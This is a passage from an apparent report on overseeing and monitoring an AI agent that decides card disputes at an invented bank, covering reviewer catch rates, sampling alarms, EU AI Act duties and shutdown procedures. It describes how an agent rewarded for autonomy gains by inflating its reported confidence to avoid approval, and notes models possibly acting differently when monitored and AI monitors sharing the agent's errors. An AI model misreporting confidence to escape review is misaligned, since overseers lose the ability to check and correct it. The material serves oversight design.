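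In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a team of agents on three experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors. Other agents also caught many errors, so a person working alone might have found more.

Checking a stranger's work is hard even for experts with plenty of time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training packages helped only modestly.

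How much a reviewer looks up probably matters more than how attentively she reads. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as a reviewer of financial drafts containing deliberate errors. The model caught none of the errors when it had no access to the companies' statements, 32% when it could look up one line, 48% with three lines and all of them with nine. The experiment didn't involve people, but anyone without access to the statements should miss the errors too. Similarly, an employee who reads only the agent's summary cannot discover that the agent misread the merchant's reply.

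Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they chose had done well.

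One study compared three groups of professionals. The first decided alone, the second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and the choices of those advised by the generic model shifted against women and Italians.

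But the professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The dispute agent's reviewers may also favor their employer, which keeps the money when a dispute is wrongly denied.

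Other users give up approval altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.

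That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors users caught. The balance between questions and interruptions also varies between datasets. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of coding sessions, found that users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than the agent asked (about 3%). Programmers can often interrupt a long task and undo a change, whereas the dispute agent sends a denial letter within seconds.

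*SWE-chat* and Anthropic's study don't explain why users stop approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests two reasons. User review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, typically showing a command but not its effect on the user's files. A bank would make the same mistake if it asked an employee to approve "deny claim 4471" without showing her the evidence and the letter.

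### Inserting known errors

A bank can measure its employees' catch rate by putting wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many the employees reject. Hsu and colleagues' draft on agent reliability, which supplied the classes for Calder's limits, recommends occasionally inserting harmless but materially incorrect proposals and intercepting them before they take effect.

For the dispute agent, testers outside Calder's department could copy closed claims and attach a wrong decision to each. They would give each copy an invented customer and a current date, then release it into the approval queue at a random time. The checking service would keep a list of the test claims, hidden from employees. If an employee approved one, the service would record the miss and send nothing to the payment system or the mail room. Employees should know that the bank runs these tests, but not which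 claims are tests.

The result gives the error rate after approval:

error after review = error before × (1 − catch rate)

If the agent gets 3% of its 20,000 monthly decisions wrong and employees catch 60% of those errors, 240 wrong decisions remain, or 1.2% of the total. If employees catch only 20%, 480 remain. This calculation assumes that employees correct every error they catch and never overturn a correct decision. Gaudeul and colleagues' results make the second assumption doubtful, so the bank should also measure how often employees reject correct proposals. If they overturned 2% of the agent's 19,400 correct decisions a month, they would create 388 new errors.

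| Catch rate | Wrong decisions if employees overturn no correct ones | Wrong decisions if they overturn 2% of correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 | 628 |
| 20% | 480 | 868 |

Without approval there would be 600, so employees who catch 60% of the agent's errors can still leave customers and the bank slightly worse off.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors employees catch. If they catch 30 of 50 inserted cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 72%, which would leave roughly 170 to 320 wrong decisions uncaught. If four months of such tests gave the same result, with 120 of 200 caught, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

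The bank also needs a separate rate for each type of error, because employees may catch errors that cost the bank money more often than errors that cost its customers money. Suppose the 30 catches consisted of 24 out of 25 wrong payments but only six out of 25 wrong denials. At these rates, employees would miss 16 of the agent's 400 wrong payments and 152 of its 200 wrong denials.

The inserted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones. Testers should copy errors that expert reviewers found in earlier decisions, because invented mistakes may be too obvious and make human approval look more effective than it is. Even the copied errors leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Testers should also avoid cases on which experts disagree, because an employee who appears to miss an error in one of them may be right. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that reviewers who judged the risk of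 125 agent actions had an agreement score of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Bainbridge's more basic objection was that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it. Employees who distrust the agent may overturn more correct decisions. Fifty inserted errors a month would raise the error rate among 20,000 proposals only from 3% to about 3.2%, and testers can tell employees afterwards which errors were planted. However, if Calder penalised employees for each miss, they would have good reason to reject anything doubtful, so the bank would catch more errors but also wrongly reject more proposals.

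### What the approval log shows

Between tests, a bank can look for signs that reviewers are approving proposals without checking them. This costs almost nothing because the bank's software already records what reviewers do. Hsu and colleagues suggest examining how long employees take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows exactly what the action will affect.

The rejection rate is especially useful because it puts an upper bound on the catch rate. Suppose employees reject eight of the agent's 4,000 monthly denials, and expert reviewers estimate that 200 of the 4,000 are wrong. Even if all eight rejections were justified, employees would have caught only 4% of the errors.

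The other signs, such as approval time, are easier to misread. An employee who approves a denial in five seconds has almost certainly not opened the merchant's documents, but one who takes 20 minutes may have been away from their desk. If managers set a minimum time, employees can wait for it to pass. The bank can therefore use logs to identify an approval step that does nothing, but it needs to insert errors to show that a step works.

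Hsu and colleagues classify a deployment by how it operates in practice, whatever its settings require. If the log shows that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, an agent that nominally acts with approval moves up a tier, which in the four stages used here means that it counts as acting alone. Calder's caps, error maximums and signed acceptance must then be adequate for an agent that nobody checks. She could restore the lower classification by hiring more reviewers or by making reviewers engage with particular hazards, for example by requiring them to open the merchant's reply before the approval button works.

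### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Many firms try to save reviewers' attention by having the agent state its confidence and sending only low-confidence cases to a person. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

Suppose half of the dispute agent's 600 errors are in the 2,000 claims on which it reports the lowest confidence. Employees who review only those claims and catch 60% of the errors in them would remove 180 errors, at a cost of about $27,000 a month. Reviewing all 20,000 claims at the same catch rate would remove 360 errors but cost about $267,000. Errors would also be more common in the smaller queue, at 15% instead of 3%, which should make it easier for reviewers to stay alert.

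The other 300 errors would take effect without review because the agent reported high confidence in them. If the agent misread a bank rule, it could make many such errors, since it would apply the rule the same way every time. Employees should therefore also review a small random sample of high-confidence claims.

This method depends on honest reports of confidence, and an agent's training can undermine them. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that an agent cannot always choose the most helpful action, report its confidence accurately and act without approval if some tasks exceed its reliable competence. It can achieve any two of these fully. In a simplified form, their agent receives

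payoff = −c × (r − p)² + a × q(r) × R

Here p is the true probability that the agent is right and r is the probability it reports. The first term penalises inaccurate reports, and c sets the size of the penalty. In the second term, R is the reward for the task, q(r) is the chance of approval at the reported confidence, and a is the weight on acting autonomously.

Suppose the bank lets the agent act alone whenever it reports at least 90%. Let c be 1, and let an approved action be worth 0.05. On a claim where the agent has an 80% chance of being right, it loses 0.01 by reporting 90% but gains 0.05 from the approval. The agent benefits from exaggerating whenever the true probability is between about 68% and 90%, and the bank would receive the same "90%" for all of these claims. Small exaggerations are also slow to detect, because halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of outcomes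 needed.

The proof assumes that the institution fixes its approval rule before the agent reports, that each decision is independent, and that the agent's private information about a task can be expressed as one probability. It also assumes that the agent's reward increases when it acts without approval. The theorem does not cover a bank that buys a model trained without such a reward, although the model may be overconfident for other reasons. But a vendor could create this reward unintentionally if it earned a fee for every claim closed without an employee and tuned the agent to increase those fees. Lovén and colleagues also tested their predictions on language models in 540 configurations, found strong support, and repeated the result on two more model families.

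They identify two solutions, commitment and separation of roles. Both keep reports accurate but give up full autonomy. A bank could separate the roles by having the chance of error estimated by another system, built by people who gain nothing when more claims go through. Using a second AI model would only partly solve the problem, since models often make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth about two independent votes once researchers allowed for shared errors. Calder's bank could more safely route claims by facts the agent doesn't control, such as whether the merchant sent any documents.

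### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and divides the duty between providers and deployers. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

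The Act's high-risk list includes systems used to assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. It also includes systems used to assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance, and those used to decide eligibility for essential public benefits. Settling a disputed card payment is not on the list, so the dispute agent would probably fall outside these duties even if the bank operated in Europe.

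The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how much time she has. Awareness may also be a weak safeguard, since training hardly improved the peer reviewers' results. The Act sets no minimum catch rate. A lender that inserts known errors and records how many its reviewers catch would have much better evidence of effective oversight than one with only a training certificate.

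### Which actions still need approval

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that human approval can remain the main safeguard. In her speech *Agents of change*, she said it is probably unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an agent does. She expects finance to become faster and more autonomous, and thinks firms may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. She noted that consumers and merchants have so far mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still execute the transactions.

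Bank of America's position that a person should approve money leaving an account is compatible with Breeden's if approval is required only for some actions. The case for approval is strongest when the payment is large and hard to recover. Breeden also said it is still unsettled who bears the loss when an agent's transaction is wrong. Human approval doesn't settle that either, but it gives the bank a chance to stop the payment before there is a loss to dispute.

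On cost alone, approval is worthwhile when

share of proposals that are wrong × catch rate × loss per error > cost of a review

A 20-minute review costs about $13. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing $50,000 transfers pays for itself when more than about one in 2,250 is wrong. Reviewing $120 credits would pay for itself only if nearly one in five were wrong, but the actual rate is one in 40. If a person had to approve every payment, Calder's employees would review 16,000 credits a month, which would cost more than $210,000 and catch errors worth at most $48,000.

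Such a rule would also leave every denial to the agent, because no money leaves an account when the bank refuses a claim. At $240 per error, reviewing denials pays for itself if more than about 9% of them are wrong. Of all 4,000 denials, 5% are wrong, but the share is 12.5% among the 800 without merchant documents. If Calder's employees catch 60% of the errors, she should have them approve those 800 and let the agent pay small claims alone. If they catch 20%, she needs to improve the review before relying on it, or stop the agent from denying such claims. An ineffective approval step may be worse than none. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent that acts without approval but has a tested safe state can be safer than one that relies on an unreliable human fallback.

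## Monitoring decisions in production

Once Ruth Calder lets the dispute agent pay small claims alone, the agent will make about 16,000 payments a month that no employee sees beforehand. If employees approve only the 800 denials without merchant documents, another 3,200 denial letters will go out without an employee reading them. The bank will have to find most errors after they take effect, and the longer that takes, the more its exposure will grow.

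### Keeping enough to reconstruct a decision

An examiner may ask in October why the agent denied a claim in February. She will rarely find the reason in an ordinary software log, because programmers write log entries to find bugs, each system has its own format, and nobody guarantees that the entries are complete. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) instead proposes one record per decision, always in the same format. Each record lists everyone who delegated authority to the agent, the rules that applied, what the control system decided, and whether each connected system carried that out. As in SAFR's audit log, staff can only add entries, and any tampering with old entries, including deletion, can be detected.

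For the invented bank, a record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for claim 4471 | What staff can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Copies of the claim, the account history and the merchant's reply | Whether the agent misread a document |
| System version | The model, instructions, bank rules and tools in use at 14:02 on 9 February 2027 | Whether other claims met the same fault |
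| Tools called | "Look up transaction" and "send letter", with what each returned | Whether a tool failed or the model erred |
| Limit checks | 79th denial of the day, below the cap of 180 | Whether the cap was working |
| Approver | None; the agent acted alone under Ruth Calder's acceptance | Who answers for the decision |
| Outcome | Letter sent 14:03; customer objected 2 March; bank paid 9 March | Whether the decision stood |

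The record of the version needs more detail than a product name. Hsu and colleagues would record the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the hosting environment, the owner and the time. Even with these details, rerunning the agent may not reproduce the denial, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The bank therefore has to store the agent's original output. It can rerun the limit checks, which give the same result every time.

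If there is no record for claim 4472, the bank can't tell whether the agent did nothing or the record is missing, unless it has planned for such gaps. Tallam wants each record to identify the related ones, so that an investigator can tell which are missing. In a test on a thousand synthetic workflows, reconstructions from partial records never left out an action that had taken place. The design has not had a comparable test on a live agent.

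Firms find such records hard to assemble. The main survey of their difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops with over 250 participants and on 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report that firms struggle to combine logs from scattered systems, and that logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent. The bank's records would be full of such data, so it has to restrict who can read them. But it can't just remove customers' names, because it will need them to find the people a fault has harmed.

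### Four warnings at different speeds

The bank can use four kinds of warning to detect problems. Knight Capital's staff received 97 e-mails that nobody was responsible for reading, so each warning needs a threshold, a recipient and a prescribed action. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops described the same weakness, saying it is often unclear what a firm plans to do once it detects an anomaly. The thresholds below are invented.

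| Warning | Arrives within | Threshold | Recipient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit breaches and tool failures | Seconds | Any attempt at a prohibited action, or five failed tool calls in ten minutes | Engineer on duty | Suspend the action; stop the agent if the cause is still unknown after 15 minutes |
| Shifts in case mix or decision rates | Hours or days | More than 165 or fewer than 104 denials in a day, or a type of claim that doubles its share in a week | Duty manager in card disputes | Have experts read 30 decisions of the type that increased; require approval if five or more are wrong |
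| Expert review of a random sample | Weeks | 23 errors in 400 decisions | Ruth Calder | Require approval for the affected type of decision |
| Complaints, appeals and losses | Months | Three successful objections in a month to the same mistake | Ruth Calder | Reopen every denial that the agent made for the same reason |

The first two are fast because software can count events without knowing whether a decision was right. On an ordinary day the agent denies about 134 of 672 claims. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 10, so thresholds of 104 and 165, three standard deviations away, would produce a false alarm about once a year. If a fault raised the share of denials from 20% to 25%, the count would average 168 and cross the upper threshold on more than half of days. The cap of 180 would stop the denials on only about one day in seven. Real claims vary more than this,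 for instance after a holiday weekend, so the bank should set its thresholds from its own history.

A change in the mix of claims can raise the error rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 8% of subscription disputes wrong and about 2.4% of everything else. If subscription disputes make up a tenth of claims, its overall error rate is about 3%. If they grow to three-tenths, the rate rises to about 4.1%.

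However, counting letters and credits does not reveal errors that cancel out. If an agent wrongly denies 100 more valid claims and wrongly pays 100 more invalid ones, it sends out the same number of letters and credits as before. Somebody who knows the rules has to read the files to find those errors.

### What a monthly sample can detect

Suppose experts review 400 randomly chosen decisions a month. If 3% of the agent's decisions are wrong, they should find 12 errors on average. The standard deviation is

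√(400 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 3.4

A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here is 12 + 3 × 3.4 = 22.2, so the alarm sounds at 23 errors. An agent whose error rate had not changed would set it off about once in 32 years.

If the true error rate rises to 5%, the agent makes 400 more wrong decisions a month, but the reviewers find only 20 errors on average, fewer than the 23 needed to trigger the alarm. The alarm goes off in a little over one month in four. The average wait is 3.6 months, and by then the agent has made about 1,450 extra wrong decisions. In one case out of seven, the alarm does not go off in the first six months.

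The bank could lower the threshold to 19, which would detect the change in 62% of months but cause a false alarm about every two and a half years. It could instead review 1,600 decisions a month and set the threshold at 69, which would detect the change in 91% of months. At 20 minutes a review and $40 an hour, the larger sample would raise the monthly cost from about $5,300 to about $21,300.

A cumulative-sum chart gets more out of the same 400 reviews by carrying small excesses forward from month to month:

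new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + errors this month − 16)

Each month, the running sum increases by the number of errors found minus 16, which is halfway between the 12 errors expected at a 3% error rate and the 20 expected at 5%. In a normal month, the sum falls back towards zero. If reviewers find 20, 19 and 18 errors in successive months, it climbs from zero to 4, 7 and 9. An alarm set at 8 would sound in the third month, although no single month reached the 23 errors needed to trigger an alarm on its own.

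| Monthly arrangement | Cost | Average wait once the rate is 5% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 reviews, alarm at 23 errors | $5,300 | 3.6 months | 32 years |
| 400 reviews, cumulative sum of 8 | $5,300 | 2.7 months | 33 years |
| 400 reviews, cumulative sum of 5 | $5,300 | 2 months | 6 years |
| 400 reviews, alarm at 19 errors | $5,300 | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1,600 reviews, alarm at 69 errors | $21,300 | 1.1 months | 39 years |

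The chart helps more with smaller changes. If the error rate rises only to 4%, the ordinary alarm at 23 takes about 18 months on average to go off, while the cumulative sum takes about ten months to reach 8.

Three standard deviations looks too cautious for this bank. If a false alarm makes employees approve every denial for a month, it costs about $53,000. With one such alarm every 2.4 years, the cost averages less than $2,000 a month, far below the extra $16,000 for the larger sample.

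Calder's own acceptance has the opposite problem. It requires approval of every denial when reviewers estimate more than 250 wrong denials a month, which means finding more than five in a sample of 400 cases. She expects them to find four on average, so an unchanged agent would exceed her limit by chance in more than one month in five. If the reviewers instead sampled 1,000 cases from the denials alone, that would happen in about one month in 25, at a cost of about $13,300 a month.

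Reviewing more cases from a risky group can reveal a fault that a random sample would miss. If the agent acts alone, one in eight of the 800 denials without merchant documents is wrong. If this rose to one in five, there would be 60 more wrong denials a month, but the overall error rate would rise only from 3% to 3.3%. With a random sample of 400 reviews, the alarm set at 23 errors would sound in fewer than one month in 100. If half of the 400 reviews came from this group and had a separate alarm set at 40 errors, that alarm would sound in slightly more than half of all months.

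That leaves only 200 reviews for the other 19,200 decisions, so the bank would be slower to notice a fault there. A second alarm also makes a false alarm more likely. Reviewers must also weight their results before reporting them. They would normally find about 30 errors in the 400 cases, which without weighting would give the agent an error rate of 7.5%.

### Outcomes that never arrive

An expert reviewing a decision can judge only what is in the file, and for some decisions the file never shows whether the decision was right. A lender learns that it approved the wrong applicant when the payments stop, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The expert can check whether the refusal followed the lender's policy, but not whether the policy was right about that applicant. If a credit agent becomes too strict, its measured performance even improves, because fewer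 of its approved borrowers default.

The lender can get some of the missing information by approving a few randomly chosen applicants just below its threshold. If it lent $2,000 to each of 100 such people and 15 repaid nothing, it would lose $30,000 and learn that the other 85 were good customers. The result would apply only to applicants close to the threshold.

In disputes and claims, a firm can often find out whether a decision was correct, but only if the customer objects. Rao and colleagues note that automated requests for feedback tend to draw answers only from unhappy users, and that people don't report problems if reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can. Many wrongly denied customers face at least one of these barriers.

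The best figures on how few people object to decisions come from US health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' alternative to the federal Medicare programme, and nearly all their members need the insurer's approval before some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses data insurers reported to the government to show that they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed denials.

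Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, and about 3.6 million others were never appealed. If those had been appealed and reversed at the same rate as the appealed ones, insurers would have reversed another 2.9 million. The true number is probably lower, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal. Not every reversal corrects an error, either, since KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the required paperwork.

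The figures can't be used to judge AI because they don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people. Insurers also report only totals for each contract, which usually covers several plans, and the data leave out the type of service. The government is piloting more detailed reports this year and expects to extend them to all plans in 2027.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 11.5% of customers denied by the dispute agent object, whether or not the denial was right. With 4,000 denials a month, 200 of them wrong, the bank would receive 460 objections, 23 of them justified. If wrong denials rose to 300 while total denials stayed the same, the bank would still receive 460 objections, so a manager who tracked only the number of complaints would miss the increase. The share of objections that employees upheld would rise from 5% to 7.5%, but only if they investigated each one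 properly.

The bank should therefore not wait for customers to come forward. Reviewers can draw denials at random and phone some of the customers to ask for evidence that never reached the file. A customer may have an e-mail from the merchant that the bank never requested, and even a careful expert would have confirmed the denial without seeing that e-mail.

### Errors that averages hide

The Medicare Advantage averages hide large differences between insurers. KFF found that denial rates ranged from 4.2% at Elevance Health to 12.8% at UnitedHealth Group. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, which denied 12.3% of requests.

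The dispute agent's average error rate can hide poor results for one group of customers in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of its claims each month come from customers who write in Spanish, and an update makes the agent misread these claims, raising its error rate on them from 3% to 15%. Its overall error rate rises only to 3.6%. The random sample of 400 claims would include about 20 from this group, and the alarm, set at 23 errors, would sound in about one month in 50.

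A separate sample of 100 Spanish-language claims, with an alarm at nine errors, would cost about $1,300 and have a 97% chance of catching the fault in the first month. But the bank has many groups to consider, and running the same test on 20 of them would cost nearly $27,000 a month and produce a false alarm about every 16 months. Splitting the daily decision counts by group costs much less. If the update's extra errors were all wrong denials, denials of Spanish-language claims would rise from about 200 a month to 320, and the bank would notice within weeks.

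Both methods work only for groups that somebody thought of and that the bank can identify in its records. Participants in the NIST workshops said they lacked information about who uses their systems and struggled to get it without collecting identifying data.

A bank can also judge some failures individually instead of averaging them with other results. Hsu and colleagues propose setting pass-or-fail floors before testing, so that one failed safety condition blocks approval however good the average is. In production, Calder might require every denial letter to state the customer's right to request documents. A single omission would then require action, even in a month when the agent was 98% accurate.

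### Monitors with the same blind spots

Expert reviews are expensive, so the bank may want a second AI model to check all 20,000 decisions. This works well if the two models make different mistakes, but recent measurements suggest that AI models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A model grading another marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It often overrated models from its own provider even more,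 so a bank that buys its agent and its monitor from one vendor may get an error rate that is too low.

Newer models share this weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. They summarise a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, by the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

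effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five small open models, each prompted in two ways, formed a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On these figures, if two such models each get eight cases in 100 wrong, about five of the errors are the same. The second model, used as a monitor, would therefore catch only about three of the first model's eight errors.

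Changing the kind of monitor may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied automated judges that score work against a written list of criteria. It found correlated errors between language models and another type of judge, called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when their instructions included warnings about its known weaknesses. The study covered only two decision models and could not determine the cause.

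None of these experiments used disputed payments, so the bank shouldn't copy their numbers, but it can measure its own. Experts who review 400 random decisions and 1,000 denials each month will find about 62 errors, and the bank can count how many of those the monitor also found. If the monitor found 20, a clean report from it is weak evidence that a decision was correct. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared mistakes. They warn against relying on the correlation alone, because when errors are concentrated in a few of the judges, the measured correlation can fall while the panel's majority decisions get worse.

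Simple software is often the better check where it can do the job. A short program can confirm that a letter went out before the deadline, contains the required sentences, and states an amount that matches the ledger. It cannot tell whether the agent misread the merchant's reply, but wording that misled the agent won't affect its checks.

### Deciding who monitors, how often and at what cost

In the NIST survey, Rao and colleagues found no settled answer on who should monitor a system, how often, or how to divide the work between people and software. Practitioners lacked agreed standards, performance baselines and thresholds. They had trouble detecting gradual changes in a system's data or performance, and they could see little of how a supplier's model worked. Some also worried that a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored. The survey collects opinions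 and published arguments, so it can't show how common each difficulty is.

A bank with a named owner can settle some of these questions itself. It can make one person responsible, set thresholds based on its own error costs, and review more often when the claims change. It has less power over a supplier that releases new features faster than the bank can work out how to monitor them, another complaint at the workshops.

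Cost was another barrier, and some participants said firms may avoid monitoring because of it. The invented bank would spend about $21,300 a month on 400 random reviews, 1,000 reviews of denials and two customer-group samples of 100. That is 8% of the cost of having employees check every decision.

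## Stopping the system and repairing its decisions

On a Monday evening, an employee notices that the dispute agent has been paying old claims a second time since Friday. The bank now has to stop the agent, decide the claims that keep arriving, and repair what the agent did over the weekend. Ruth Calder should settle the order of these jobs in advance, because each hour of discussion costs another $1,680 in repeat payments.

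### The stop procedure

For the invented bank, the procedure could have eight steps:

1. Halt new actions. An employee changes one setting in the checking service, which then refuses every request from the agent.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials. Engineers disable its logins and access tokens, in case a forgotten program lets it bypass the checking service.
3. Hold queued and half-finished work. Engineers freeze credits that are waiting to post and letters that are waiting to print, and list every claim on which the agent has completed only some of its actions.
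4. Switch to the fallback. New claims go to employees.
5. Restore a known version. Engineers copy the faulty version and its logs as evidence, then install an earlier version in a test system and try it with current data, tools and bank rules.
6. Find the affected cases.
7. Correct them and compensate the customers.
8. Decide whether to restart.

Employees can carry out the first four steps without knowing the cause of the fault, so they shouldn't wait for a diagnosis. One workshop of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, has proposed its own sequence for AI failures. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, which record members' views and not official policy, list the steps as identifying the type of failure, detecting it from observable signals, gathering the minimum evidence needed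 to diagnose it, and applying predefined controls to contain it. A bank would do best to work through that sequence beforehand for each fault it can foresee. If employees start it only after an alarm, containment comes last and the agent keeps acting while they investigate.

The queued work needs the most judgement. If the payment system posts credits once an hour, more than 20 of the agent's credits may be waiting when somebody orders the stop. Employees have to check them one by one, because releasing them all would let more wrong payments through and cancelling them all would leave some customers with letters about credits they won't receive.

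Rolling back to an earlier version may also be unsafe or impossible. When Knight Capital rolled back its software, the fault spread to seven healthy servers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned in a June 2026 consultation report that rollback can be impossible for some AI systems. The bank must therefore be able to leave the agent off until engineers have a version they trust.

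### Who may order a stop

Calder can stop the agent without anyone's consent, but the agent also runs when she is off duty. The engineer on duty and the duty manager in card disputes therefore need the same power, and the bank should promise not to penalise them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Such a stop does little harm here, since each hour delays 28 claims that the bank normally has ten business days to decide. Restarting is riskier, so only Calder should order it, after an independent reviewer has checked the repair.

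Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that few banks can answer the question in their title, and that a kill switch may be of little use to a bank that can't. Wolters Kluwer, a supplier of compliance software, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% named kill-switch protocols and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. This is some evidence of poor preparation, but American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates it. A bank could have a working kill switch and still be least prepared in that area, so the survey doesn't show how many banks have none.

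Some triggers should stop the agent without waiting for a person. Software can act alone when the signal is unambiguous and a false alarm would do little harm. The table is an invented example in which a person decides only when the evidence needs interpretation.

| Trigger | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches a cap | Software | Suspend the capped type of action |
| The ledger shows a credit that the checking service didn't approve | Software | Stop the agent and disable its logins |
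| The bank's systems cannot save a decision record | Software | Stop the agent |
| The engineer on duty doesn't answer an alert within 15 minutes | Software | Stop the agent |
| The number of denials in a day is unusual | Duty manager | Have experts read a sample, then decide |
| The monthly review or complaints exceed a threshold | Ruth Calder | Require approval or stop the agent |

### Why the old version leaves wrong decisions in force

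Suppose version 3 of the agent contains the fault, and engineers go back to version 2. Version 2 then decides new claims, but every credit and letter that version 3 issued still stands. Version 2 does not reopen closed claims because it receives only open ones.

Restoring the bank's data wouldn't help either. If engineers replaced the ledger with Friday's backup, the repeat payments would disappear from the bank's records, but the customers would still have the money. The bank would also lose its records of every legitimate transaction since Friday. Restoring data is the right repair when the records themselves are wrong, such as when an agent has deleted or overwritten case files.

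To correct an action's effect on a customer, the bank needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one. Both actions stay on record, so an examiner can follow what happened. Redress also makes up for the harm the first action caused before it was offset.

| Repair | After a repeat payment of $120 | After a wrong denial of $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Data restoration | Corrects the case file if the fault damaged it | Corrects the case file if the fault damaged it |
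| Compensating action | Notify the customer and take back $120, if the account terms allow it | Credit $120 and send a corrected letter |
| Redress | Refund any fee that the bank's debit causes | Repay overdraft fees, interest and other losses |

A bank may still have to make the third repair after completing the first two. A customer who receives her $120 six months late may have paid $35 in overdraft fees because of the denial, and she shouldn't have to work out that connection herself. The bank can search its own records for fees it charged her during those six months and refund them without requiring a claim. It has to ask her about losses elsewhere, such as a landlord's late charge.

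### Sagas

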